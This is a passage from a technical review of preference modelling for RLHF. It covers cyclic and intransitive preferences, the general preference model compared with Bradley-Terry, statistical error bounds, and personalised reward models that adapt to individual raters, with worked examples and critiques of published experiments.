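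Separate estimates are less accurate than pooled ones here, although the two figures alone do not prove it because both are upper bounds. If all ten responses are equally good, a direct calculation shows that the largest of the 45 errors stays within 0.35 at least 95% of the time with separate estimates, and within 0.16 with pooled ones.

The more serious limitation is that the first estimator shares no information between pairs. A neural general preference model does, because the same weights produce every embedding. The example therefore measures how much reliability is lost by learning each pair separately. Allowing cycles should reduce reliability by at most that much, and the reduction may be much smaller in a trained model.

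### How strong a cyclic pattern has to be

Formenti and colleagues assume there are no cycles. The calculation below extends their example to find how strong a cyclic pattern must be before separate estimates become more accurate. It does not appear in their paper.

The theory uses a result that *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) builds on. Any table of pairwise margins splits in exactly one way into a transitive part, which a set of rewards can reproduce, and a cyclic part orthogonal to it. For K responses, the transitive part has K − 1 dimensions and the cyclic part has (K − 1)(K − 2)/2. With ten responses, these are 9 and 36, so a model that learns every pair separately uses four fifths of its dimensions for the cyclic part. If the preferences contain no cyclic part, those 36 dimensions fit only noise.

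Call the cyclic part of one pair's probability c. When raters are close to evenly divided, the observed share for a pair has a variance of v = 1/(4n), and this is the expected squared error of the separate estimate. The pooled estimate for A against B counts the direct comparison twice and each of 2(K − 2) indirect comparisons once, all divided by K. Its variance is

(4 + 2(K − 2)) × v / K² = 2v/K

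The pooled estimate also misses the cyclic part entirely, which adds c² to its expected squared error. Separate estimates are therefore more accurate only if v is less than 2v/K + c², or

c² > v(1 − 2/K)

The table gives the smallest c that satisfies this.

| Labels per pair | 4 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.045 |

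With ten responses and 20 labels per pair, the cyclic part has to move a probability by about 10 points, enough to turn an even split into 60 to 40. With only one label per pair, as is usual in preference datasets, the threshold is close to 0.5, the largest possible value of c. The figures in that row are somewhat too high, because such lopsided pairs have less noise than evenly split ones. Whether human preferences contain cyclic parts this large is an empirical question.

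Singh and Davidov show that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, but the margins do not add up, since A should beat C by more than it beats B. Under the straight-line model, the best rewards predict 60%, 60% and 70% for these pairs. Each prediction is off by 10 points but still favours the response most raters prefer. A general preference model could therefore lower the log loss here without improving pair accuracy. Its pair accuracy rises only where the cyclic part is strong enough to reverse a preference.

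### Allowing cycles while sharing information

Statisticians have studied the range of assumptions between learning every pair separately and Bradley-Terry by comparing how fast the best possible estimator's error falls as the number of items grows. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) analysed the case with one comparison per pair.

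One of their assumptions, strong stochastic transitivity, keeps the single ranking but drops the formula. It requires only that if A ranks above B, then A is at least as likely as B to beat any third item. This permits preferences that no single number per item could produce. In their illustration, buyers comparing two cars choose by comfort unless one is more fuel-efficient by at least 10 kilometres per litre, in which case they always choose the more efficient one. Buyers may then choose car 1 over car 2 more reliably than car 3 over car 4, but car 1 over car 3 less reliably than car 2 over car 4. One reward per car cannot produce this pattern, because r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4) implies r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4).

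Shah and colleagues prove that, despite this freedom, the error falls almost as fast as under Bradley-Terry. However, their best estimator takes a lot of computation because it has to search through every possible ordering of the items.

Weak stochastic transitivity is a much looser assumption. It only rules out cycles among majority preferences, so if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. Shah and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimation under this assumption is almost as inaccurate as under no assumption. A scalar model therefore needs less data because its rewards tie the strength of one preference to the strength of others, not because it forbids cycles.

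A model can tie pairs together and still allow cycles. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, assume only that the table of scores is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of it. Short embeddings like those of Zhang and colleagues produce tables of exactly this kind. Lee and Chen prove that the average squared error of their estimator is at most proportional to

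C / √(pK)

where K is the number of items, p is the share of pairs that anyone has compared, and C grows with the number and strength of the patterns. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in general. The estimator works even when p is small, so it can predict pairs that nobody has compared, which separate estimates cannot do.

| Assumption | Cycles possible? | Worst-case squared error, one comparison per pair |
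|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | Falls as 1/K |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | No | Falls almost as fast as 1/K |
| Approximately low rank | Yes | Falls as C/√K |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | No | Does not fall to zero |
| None | Yes | Does not fall to zero |

Quadrupling the number of items cuts the squared error to a quarter under Bradley-Terry but only to a half under Lee and Chen's assumption. Allowing cycles therefore increases the error moderately, and the increase grows with the complexity of the patterns the model has to capture. In Lee and Chen's tests on sports and e-sports results, their method predicted better than Bradley-Terry where the data were intransitive, as in the video game StarCraft II, and still predicted well where a ranking largely fitted the data.

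For ten responses, a two-number embedding has eight more free parameters than a scalar model, whereas estimating each pair separately adds 36. If estimation noise grows in proportion to the number of free parameters, using the embedding instead of separate estimates lowers the break-even threshold at 20 labels per pair from 0.10 to about 0.05. This applies only if the embedding can represent the cyclic pattern.

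None of these rates transfers directly to reward modelling. They apply to a growing set of items that people compare with one another, whereas a preference dataset has a few responses to each of many prompts. A neural network has to generalize across prompts, and the theorems do not cover how well it does so.

### Whether a richer representation can hurt a scalar model

Cyclic preferences cause problems for scalar models too. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how these problems depend on the representation, the internal features from which the network computes its reward. Responses with identical features must get identical rewards, which happens more often with a coarse representation than with a fine one.

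Their starting point is the excess loss, which is the difference between a reward model's log loss and that of a perfect model of the pooled preferences. They prove that it is the sum of two terms:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

For each pair, both terms use the average true probability over all pairs that have the same representation. The embedding loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from these averages, so it measures what the representation discards. The agreement cost is the divergence of the averages from the reward model's predictions, so it measures how far the averaged preferences are from fitting a single set of rewards.

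Dong, Yu and Poupart argue that refining the representation reduces the embedding loss but exposes more cycles, which raises the agreement cost. If so, a scalar reward model would do best with a representation of intermediate richness.

An example with three responses illustrates the argument. Two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first, which forms a cycle. A coarse representation merges the first and third responses. One third of raters prefer the second response to the first, and two thirds prefer it to the third. These average to 50%, so the model predicts no preference between any two responses. A fine representation keeps all three responses apart, but the best scalar rewards are then equal, and the prediction is again 50% for every pair.

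The loss is the same in both cases. A prediction of 50% when the truth is two thirds costs

(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) = 0.057

nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) for each pair of different responses. With the coarse representation all of it is embedding loss, and with the fine one all of it is agreement cost. Refinement moves 0.057 nats from one term to the other and leaves the total unchanged.

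More generally, the lowest attainable total loss cannot rise when the finer representation preserves every distinction that the coarser one makes. Any reward function that worked with the coarse features is still available with the fine ones, since it need not use the extra detail. Dong, Yu and Poupart assume this kind of nesting. Yet their main theorem gives a lower bound on the loss whose two parts move in opposite directions as the representation becomes finer. A lower bound can rise while the lowest attainable loss falls, but the theorem also depends on a restriction that excludes some of the better reward functions.

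The restriction requires the reward model's prediction for every pair to be no further from 50% than the averaged probability is. This can be severe when the preferences do not fit a ranking, although Dong, Yu and Poupart describe it as mild. For example, suppose raters are evenly split between A and B and between B and D, but 90% prefer A to D. The lowest attainable excess loss per pair is as follows.

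| Representation | Any rewards allowed | Only rewards within the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse (merges B and D) | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Fine (separates all three) | 0.049 | 0.123 |

Refinement helps unless the restriction is imposed, in which case the fine representation has to predict exactly 50% for A against B and for B against D. All three rewards must then be equal, so the model cannot represent the one strong preference in the data. The restriction causes this harm, and nobody imposes it when training a reward model.

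Dong, Yu and Poupart also report experiments on simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. They grouped items by their features at increasing levels of detail and fitted one score per group. As detail increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level. The total could not have risen again if the groups were nested and the fit was exact, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. One possible explanation is that they fitted the scores by gradient descent with ever smaller steps, which may have stopped short of the best fit when there were many groups.

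They also evaluated direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The explanation is clearer for DPO. They kept the trained language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so nothing was refitted as the groups became finer.

The estimates for the real datasets also use all the data and hold out no comparisons, so they do not measure overfitting. Overfitting is the best reason to expect an intermediate optimum in practice. Finer groups leave fewer comparisons for each score, and at some point the extra noise will outweigh the extra detail. That would be the ordinary trade-off between bias and variance, and it would arise even if the preferences had no cycles.

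Dong, Yu and Poupart study repeated training, in which each round fits a reward and then shifts the responses towards those that score highly. They prove that neither source of loss has to shrink from round to round, and the total loss rose over ten simulated rounds. The nesting argument does not apply because the responses being compared change. However, their procedure has no penalty for drifting away from the original responses, so it is harsher than standard RLHF.

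The decomposition of error into embedding loss and agreement cost is the only part of the trade-off that holds up, and it helps in deciding when to drop the single ranking. A general preference model can remove the agreement cost but not the embedding loss, because it also cannot distinguish responses with identical features. As base language models improve and their representations become finer, agreement cost should make up a growing share of the error that remains in a scalar model with ample data, unless the preferences contain no cyclic part, in which case that share is zero.

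### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when its assumptions fail

Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with a fine representation and unlimited data, a scalar model converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences. To measure the error that remains, they simulated two sets of preferences with the same closest Bradley-Terry model, one that followed the model exactly and one that departed from it. As the number of training comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. Some of the 6.6 points is still estimation error, but most of the gap between the two sets is error that more data will not remove.

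Pukdee and colleagues also show that Bradley-Terry holds exactly, whatever the source of the preferences, if the preferred and rejected responses to a given prompt are statistically independent of each other in the dataset. Developers can arrange this by having one system write good responses and another write bad ones. Under this condition, the reward of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the preferred responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. A dataset violates the condition if someone creates the preferred responses by editing the rejected ones, and Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating that violation as a warning sign.

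When the model is wrong, the closest fit depends on how often raters compare each pair. In the earlier cycle, 90% of raters prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A, and equal numbers of each comparison lead to a prediction of 50% for every pair. Suppose instead that the dataset has ten times as many comparisons of A with B, and of B with C, as of C with A. The fit with the lowest log loss then gives A the highest reward and C the lowest. It predicts that 81% will prefer A to B, 81% will prefer B to C, and 95% will prefer A to C, although only 10% actually prefer A to C.

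The raters' preferences are the same in both datasets, and only the choice of pairs differs. The mistake would barely lower accuracy on a held-out test drawn from the second dataset. Only one test comparison in 21 would be between A and C, so the scalar model would reach a pair accuracy of 86%, close to the 90% that a perfect model could reach.

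## Theory: the cost of distinguishing raters

A general preference model can reproduce every cycle in the pooled data and still give all raters the same prediction. To predict people individually, a model needs parameters specific to each rater, which it usually has to estimate from only a few of that rater's comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs from each rater depends on how much other raters' judgements reveal about that rater.

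### From one shared reward to one model each

The table orders the main architectures roughly by how much they let raters differ. All of them give each rater a single ranking of the responses.

| Architecture | Shared by all raters | Specific to a new rater | Numbers to fit for a new rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Everything | Nothing | 0 |
| Weighted features | Features of the responses | One weight per feature | Typically 2 to 128 |
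| Prototype mixture | K prototypes and a measure of distance | One share per prototype | K − 1 |
| Inferred latent variable | An encoder and a reward model | A vector that the encoder computes | 0 |
| Separate models | Nothing | A whole reward model | 4,096 for one linear layer, billions for a full network |

Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues and *LoRe* all use weighted features. A network reads the prompt and the response and computes d features, φ₁ to φ_d. The reward for rater h is

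r_h = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

where the weights belong to the rater. Suppose there are two features, length and formality, and that response A scores 2 and 0 on them while B scores 0 and 1. A rater with weights of 1 and 1 gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, and so prefers A with a probability of 73%. A rater with weights of −1 and 1 gives them −2 and 1, and prefers B with a probability of 95%.

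For a new rater, developers freeze the features and fit only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no suboptimal local optima. Training the features is harder because the model has to learn features and weights together. Only their products affect the predictions, so doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves the predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied less between training runs when they both penalised large weights and started from a matrix decomposition of the raters' choices.

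*LoRe* requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. A rater who dislikes length then cannot have a weight of −1 on that feature, so the model needs another feature that rewards brevity.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) starts from an older idea in psychology, the ideal point. Each rater has a point in the space of possible responses and likes a response more the closer it is to that point. The model places this point at a weighted average of K prototypes. If there are two prototypes, a terse answer and a detailed one, a single number fixes where a rater lies between them. The model cannot represent a rater outside the region the prototypes enclose, such as someone who mainly wants jokes. A second version replaces distance with a similarity score, which *LoRe* points out makes it a special case of weighted features. Prototype mixtures are therefore not always more expressive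 than weighted features.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that adapts to a new rater without further fitting. An encoder network reads a few of the rater's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a latent vector, a list of numbers meant to summarise the person's tastes. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input and can combine it with the text in any way, so raters can differ in more than the weights they give to a fixed set of features.

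Training includes a penalty for moving the distribution away from a standard one that is the same for everybody. If the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for one of the numbers, the penalty is a chosen multiple of

(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / 2

The KL penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, values that convey nothing about the rater. For a rater at μ = 2 with σ = 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 nats before multiplication. The latent vector is worth using only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty.

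Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model can learn to ignore the latent vector, especially when data are sparse and the reward network is powerful enough to fit the choices from the text alone. It then scores responses the same way for every rater, as a pooled model would. They tested for this by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in all of a rater's comparisons, which creates an imaginary rater with the opposite tastes. On a toy dataset about pets, an encoder built on a language model with 3 billion parameters gave the imaginary rater the opposite vector. An encoder built on a model with 8 billion parameters gave both raters the same vector, so it had learned nothing about either rater's tastes.

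A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much it lets raters differ. With 1,000 raters and ten features or prototypes, the formulas in *LoRe* give about 51,000 trainable parameters for its own model and 2.4 million each for its versions of the prototype mixture and the latent-variable model. Raters share nearly all of the 2.4 million. A separate linear layer for each rater would need 4.1 million parameters, none of them shared, so one rater's data would not help predict another's preferences.

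### Why new comparisons cannot replace new raters

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that separates the number of raters from the number of comparisons. They assume that m raters come from the population at random and that each judges n pairs. For any one preference model, chosen in advance, the bound limits the gap between its average loss on these mn comparisons and its average loss over the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

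(1 / 3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

The loss is log loss, capped and rescaled to between 0 and 1. W is the variance within raters, or how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. B is the variance between raters, or how much the average loss varies from person to person. The term g depends on the required confidence and equals 3.7 at 95%.

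The proof first averages the loss for each rater. These m averages are independent of one another, and each has a variance of W/n + B. Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent quantities can stray from its expected value, then gives the result. When m is large, the bound is close to

√( 2g × (W/(mn) + B/m) )

Here the total number of comparisons, mn, divides W, but only the number of raters divides B. If a model happens to suit the 100 people in the dataset unusually well, asking them more questions will give a more precise estimate of how well it suits them, but not of how well it suits anyone else.

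Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons, with W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

With 100 raters, even an unlimited number of comparisons from each would reduce the bound only from 0.043 to 0.042. The standard error, √((W/n + B)/m), measures the typical gap rather than a guaranteed limit. By that measure, 10,000 raters are about 4.6 times as informative as 100, compared with 7 times using the bounds.

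Kish's design effect gives the same answer. A fifth of the total variance lies between raters, so ρ is 0.2, and with 100 comparisons per rater the design effect is 20.8. The 10,000 comparisons from 100 people give about as much information as 480 comparisons from 480 different people.

### One comparison each is too few

The bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater, but such a dataset cannot train a rater-specific model. With only one choice per person, we cannot tell whether a 51 to 49 split, as in the earlier example, means that people have different tastes or that they are nearly indifferent. We also cannot tell whether the people who like short answers tend to like informal ones, because nobody has judged both. Features that capture how tastes vary between people depend on such correlations.

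Observing such links requires at least two comparisons per rater, which raises the bound only a little. In the example, the bound is 0.007 for 5,000 raters with two comparisons each and 0.009 for 2,000 raters with five each. Estimating an individual's weights takes more comparisons, but not everyone in the training data needs accurate weights. The features can be learned from many people with a few comparisons each, while a new user's weights come from that user's own adaptation examples.

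Recruiting people also costs money. Suppose that recruiting one rater costs as much as collecting c comparisons. For a fixed budget, a short calculation shows that the standard error is lowest when each rater makes

n = √(c × W/B)

comparisons. With the variances above and c = 25, that is ten comparisons each. The number grows when the same person's judgements vary a lot and shrinks when people differ a lot from one another.

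Several people also need to judge the same prompts, which PRISM's participants did not do. Shenfeld and colleagues consider learning the features ill-posed without this overlap, and note that few datasets have several people judging the same pair.

### When a larger set of models wins

So far the bound covers one model chosen in advance. Training instead picks the best-fitting model from a large set, and a large set is more likely to contain one that fits the sample by luck. Barreto and colleagues measure the size of the set by N, the number of models needed to match every model in it to within a tolerance α, where the match must hold for the loss on every possible comparison. With g = ln(2N/δ), they prove that

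loss of the fitted model ≤ loss of the best model in the set + 2 × (bound + 2α)

where "bound" is the earlier formula with the new g, and W and B come from the model in the set whose loss varies most.

The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as N increases. With 1,000 raters, ten comparisons each and the same variances, raising N from a thousand to a million increases twice the bound from 0.042 to 0.057. Allowing each person a separate model increases the number of candidates far more. With N candidate models per person and H people in the population, there are N^H combinations, and the logarithm is H times as large. Even with three candidates per person, the guarantee exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, however many of the H people supply data. This is expected, because fitting separate models to the people in the dataset gives no information about the others.

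Weighted features avoid the problem if the procedure for adapting to a new rater counts as part of the model. Once the features are fixed, the adaptation examples determine the weights, so only the choice of features adds to N, and N does not grow with the population.

If all raters have the same preferences, the best pooled model is as good as the best rater-specific one. The larger set of rater-specific models then has a larger bound without containing a better model, so it may need more data to reach the same loss.

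If raters disagree, the best model in the larger set has a lower loss, which may justify the larger bound. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% do so with probability 0.2. Always predicting A is right 62% of the time, while predicting A for the first group and B for the second is right 86% of the time. If the second group instead chose A with probability 0.55, A would be the best prediction for both groups and would be right 76% of the time, so distinguishing raters could improve only the log loss.

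Barreto and colleagues also suggest that disagreement could make the bound's variance term smaller for the larger, rater-specific set, because rater-specific models may serve people more evenly and so have a smaller B. Their proof does not support this, because it requires the highest value of W/n + B among all the models in the set. The rater-specific set includes every pooled model, so its highest value cannot be lower. Any advantage must come from its best model's lower loss.

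The number of features determines where a model falls between pooled and separate. A model with one feature, weighted the same for everyone, is pooled. If there are as many features as raters, training could give each rater a private feature, with a weight of 1 for that rater and 0 for everyone else. The model would then consist of separate reward models that share a network. A new rater would have no private feature, so the model could represent their preferences only as a mixture of other people's features.

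More features also mean more weights to estimate from the same adaptation examples. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with 40 answers per new rater, accuracy improved little beyond six features. A model can also perform much better on familiar raters than on new ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compared Shenfeld and colleagues' method with a pooled model on simulated raters. Their method beat the pooled model by 4 points on raters from the training data but lost to it by 9 on new raters. The comparison does not show whether too many features were the cause.

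### How much data prototypes can save

Chen and colleagues prove a more specific result for prototype mixtures. Let D be the length of the embedding that represents each response. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the fitted model's loss on new comparisons by familiar raters exceeds that of the best prototype mixture by at most

√( (D² + KD + Km) / (mn) )

The numerator counts the values the model has to learn: D² for a shared measure of distance, KD for the prototypes and Km for the raters' weights. The denominator is the total number of comparisons. If there are at least about D² raters, the shared parts add very little to the comparisons needed from each rater, and the expression reduces to about √(K/n). The number of comparisons needed per rater then grows with K, the number of prototypes. In an earlier analysis, which gave every rater an unrestricted ideal point, it grew with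 D. With five prototypes and 100-dimensional embeddings, the number needed per rater could be twenty times smaller, although the constants prevent us from turning the expression into actual numbers of comparisons.

The theorem assumes that the measure of distance is a linear transformation of the embeddings, and that each comparison pairs two responses drawn independently and uniformly from a sphere. Two chatbot responses to the same prompt are usually much more alike than two such random draws. The guarantee is also relative to the best prototype mixture, which may be a poor fit for raters outside the region that the prototypes enclose.

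The biggest obstacle is the required number of raters. For the 4,096-number embeddings used in *LoRe*, D² is about 17 million. PRISM's 1,500 participants would satisfy the condition only for embeddings of up to 38 numbers. Prototype mixtures may still work well with far fewer raters, particularly if only a few directions in the embedding matter, but the theorem would not explain why.

For new raters, Chen and colleagues obtain a limit of about

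√( (D² + DK²) / m ) + √( K/n )

where n is now also the number of adaptation examples. The left-hand term measures how well the shared parts carry over to new people, and it contains m but not n. As in the bound from Barreto and colleagues, more comparisons from the same training raters cannot reduce it.

### How far to trust a rater's own data

A developer can use shrinkage to combine the pooled estimate with a rater's own, giving the rater's estimate more weight as that person supplies more data. Raj applies shrinkage to the slope and offset of each rater's scores, but the formula works for any quantity that varies between people.

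Suppose raters' true values have a variance of τ² around the population average, and a rater's own estimate has a sampling variance of V. If the own estimate gets a weight of ω and the population average gets 1 − ω, the expected squared error, averaged over raters, is

ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ²

The first term is noise from the rater's small sample, and the second is error from treating the rater as average. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives ωV = (1 − ω)τ², and therefore

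ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

With little data, V is large and the weight is close to 0, so the result is close to the pooled estimate. As the data grows, V approaches 0 and the weight approaches 1, so the result approaches a separate estimate for each rater.

In the earlier example, raters prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time on average. If individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, then τ² = 0.01 and the variance of a single choice averages 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.23 across raters, so V = 0.23/n. One rater chose the shorter answer in 4 of 5 comparisons and another in 80 of 100.

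| | 5 comparisons | 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's own estimate | 80% | 80% |
| Weight on it (ω) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Combined estimate | 64% | 76% |
| Typical error, own estimate | 21 points | 4.8 points |
| Typical error, population average | 10 points | 10 points |
| Typical error, combined | 9 points | 4.3 points |

In this example the weight is n/(n + 23), so shrinkage has the same effect as adding 23 imaginary comparisons by an average rater. The shrunken estimate is only slightly more accurate than the population average at five comparisons, and only slightly more accurate than the rater's own estimate at 100. Its expected error is never higher than that of either alternative, provided τ² and V are right.

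Developers have to estimate τ² from the data. The estimates for individual raters vary more than the true values do, because sampling noise adds V to the variance. With five comparisons per rater, the observed variance in the example would be about 0.056, and subtracting 0.046 for noise leaves 0.01. If the result is negative, the data show no sign that raters differ, and the usual practice is to set τ² to zero, which gives every rater the pooled estimate.

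Raj proves that estimating τ² adds little error when there are many raters. Apart from a term that shrinks exponentially, the expected error is at most 1 + c/m times what it would be if τ² were known. The proof assumes normally distributed values, a known population average, known sampling variances and a separate group of raters for estimating τ². The bound is loose. For PRISM's 1,394 usable raters, the stated constants give a bound of 38% more error than if τ² were known. In a simulation matched to PRISM but without the separate group, the error was about 0.2% higher.

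The penalties in other architectures have a similar effect, but the value they pull towards matters. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which pulls a new rater's weights towards zero. Before the rater has given any answers, the model predicts 50% for every pair, which is worse than a pooled model. Chen and colleagues suggest starting new raters from the average weights of the known ones, which should matter most for the first few answers. Barreto and colleagues fit new raters without any pull towards the average, and in their experiments the model did worse than a pooled one after five answers but better after ten.

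Shrinkage minimises the average error over raters, but it increases the error for unusual raters with little data. A rater who prefers the shorter answer 90% of the time and has made five comparisons would get a combined estimate of 65% on average. The typical error would be 25 points, compared with 13 for an estimate based only on the rater's own five comparisons. Raj reports that shrinkage hurt 28% of raters on PRISM, and recommends checking its effect on minority raters wherever extreme preferences matter. More data from the same rater reduces the error, and after 100 comparisons this rater's combined estimate would be 84% on average.

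## Experiments with constructed preferences

A rater-specific model may fail to beat a pooled one on human data because the raters have similar tastes, because each rater supplied too few comparisons, or because the model is poor. Researchers can separate these explanations by constructing the preferences themselves. They choose a rule that decides every comparison, so they know what each rater prefers and can vary the disagreement, noise or cycles while keeping everything else fixed.

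The choice of rule also determines which models can do well. A model that weights features has an advantage if the researchers define their raters by weights on features. Such an experiment can test whether the model finds that structure from a limited number of comparisons, but not whether human preferences have it.

### Cycles built from ratings

Zhang and colleagues built preference cycles from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when the criterion changes between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on truthfulness, and C might beat A on helpfulness. They recorded each result as a preference. They made four datasets this way, each leaving out a different criterion and containing between 216 and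 363 instances.

Both kinds of model started from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. The general preference model scored 100% on all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar model must get at least one preference in every cycle wrong, so it can score at most 67% on complete cycles of three. The Bradley-Terry model came close to that limit on three of the datasets.

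It is unclear whether the models had already seen the scored comparisons in training. Zhang and colleagues describe the figures as test accuracy "on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs". If they trained on two preferences from each cycle and tested on the third, a scalar model that had learned the first two would get nearly every test pair wrong, but the Bradley-Terry model scored far above zero. If they tested on cycles from new prompts, the general preference model would have to infer from the text alone which criterion decided each comparison, and a perfect score would be very surprising.

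Memorisation is a more likely explanation. Training ran for 50 passes over at most 363 instances, whereas one pass is usual. The perfect scores confirm that the general preference model can represent cycles, as the theory guarantees, but they are not good evidence that it can predict new ones.

These cycles also need not reflect anyone's actual preferences. A judge who added up the ratings would give each response one total, and totals cannot form a cycle. A scalar model given the criterion for each comparison could also fit all three preferences. The cycles exist only because the data combine several criteria without recording which one decided each comparison.

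### The general preference model on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two models on RewardBench, a public benchmark that was not designed to contain cycles. Each item has a prompt and two responses, one designated as better and the other as worse. The Chat-Hard category contains trick questions and subtle differences between instructions. The researchers trained the models on about 80,000 comparisons from a separate collection, starting from either Gemma-2B-it or the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows pair accuracy in per cent.

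| Base model | Preference model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 67.3 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| | General, 2 numbers | 77.4 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 80.3 |
| | General, 4 numbers | 78.8 | 72.6 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| | General, 6 numbers | 79.6 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 82.3 |
| | General, 8 numbers | 78.5 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 81.0 |
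| Llama 8B | Bradley-Terry | 88.6 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 90.6 |
| | General, 2 numbers | 91.6 | 88.4 | 90.7 | 94.8 | 91.4 |
| | General, 4 numbers | 93.3 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 95.7 | 91.6 |
| | General, 6 numbers | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 96.4 | 91.9 |
| | General, 8 numbers | 93.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 91.9 |

The general preference model has a higher average than Bradley-Terry at every embedding size, mainly because of gains in the two chat categories. It does worse on safety at every size with Gemma and at three of the four sizes with Llama. It also does worse on reasoning at every size with Llama.

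The gain with Gemma is large and holds across designs. Zhang and colleagues tried four embedding sizes, each with and without the prompt-dependent gate and with and without rescaling the embeddings to length 1, and all 16 versions beat Bradley-Terry by more than five points. With Llama, the advantage depends on the design. The 16 averages run from 90.2% to 91.9%, a wider range than the headline gain of 1.3 points, and three are below Bradley-Terry's 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues also chose the best embedding size by its score on the benchmark itself, which favours the model with more versions to choose from.

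These gains probably do not come from the ability to represent cycles. Each item has only one better and one worse response, so a scalar model could in principle get every item right. If cycles in the training data had limited Bradley-Terry's accuracy, the theory suggests that they would account for a larger share of its errors with a better base model. But the best general preference model removed 30% of Bradley-Terry's errors with Gemma and only 14% with Llama, the better base model.

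Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the general preference model also had bounded scores, a gate, and a scaling constant that Zhang and colleagues tuned on validation data. A scalar model with bounded scores and a tuned scale would have been a useful control.

### Raters who like or dislike thirteen properties of a text

Barreto and colleagues constructed differences between raters instead of cycles. They took pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, 60,829 for training and 985 for testing, and computed 13 properties of each response:

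- its length, average sentence length and average word length
- the proportions of vowels and of punctuation marks among its characters
- how often neighbouring words alliterate
- the proportions of adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns
- the proportions of words that are synonyms of a word in the prompt, antonyms of one, or repeated from it

Each simulated rater likes or dislikes each of the 13 properties, which allows 2¹³, or 8,192, different raters. The rater adds up the liked properties, subtracts the disliked ones, and always chooses the response with the higher total. The probability p that a rater likes any given property controls how much raters agree. Raters disagree most at p = 0.5 and become nearly identical as p approaches 1.

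The reward-feature model, which learns shared features and a set of weights for each rater, had to infer these tastes from the text, the choices and the raters' ID numbers, without access to the 13 properties. In the standard set-up, Barreto and colleagues trained it on 60 raters with p = 0.7 and tested it on 500 new raters. They compared it with several alternatives, all based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

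| Model | Adaptation examples per new rater | Accuracy on new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | None | 62.6% |
| Pooled features, new final layer for each rater | 10 | 62.9% |
| Non-linear, 3 hidden layers | 10 | 55.4% |
| Non-linear, 3 hidden layers | 100 | 57.1% |
| Non-linear, 5 hidden layers | 10 | 52.4% |
| Non-linear, 5 hidden layers | 100 | 56.2% |
| Reward features (32) | 1 | 54.8% |
| Reward features (32) | 5 | 58.9% |
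| Reward features (32) | 10 | 70.5% |
| Reward features (32) | 30 | 76.6% |
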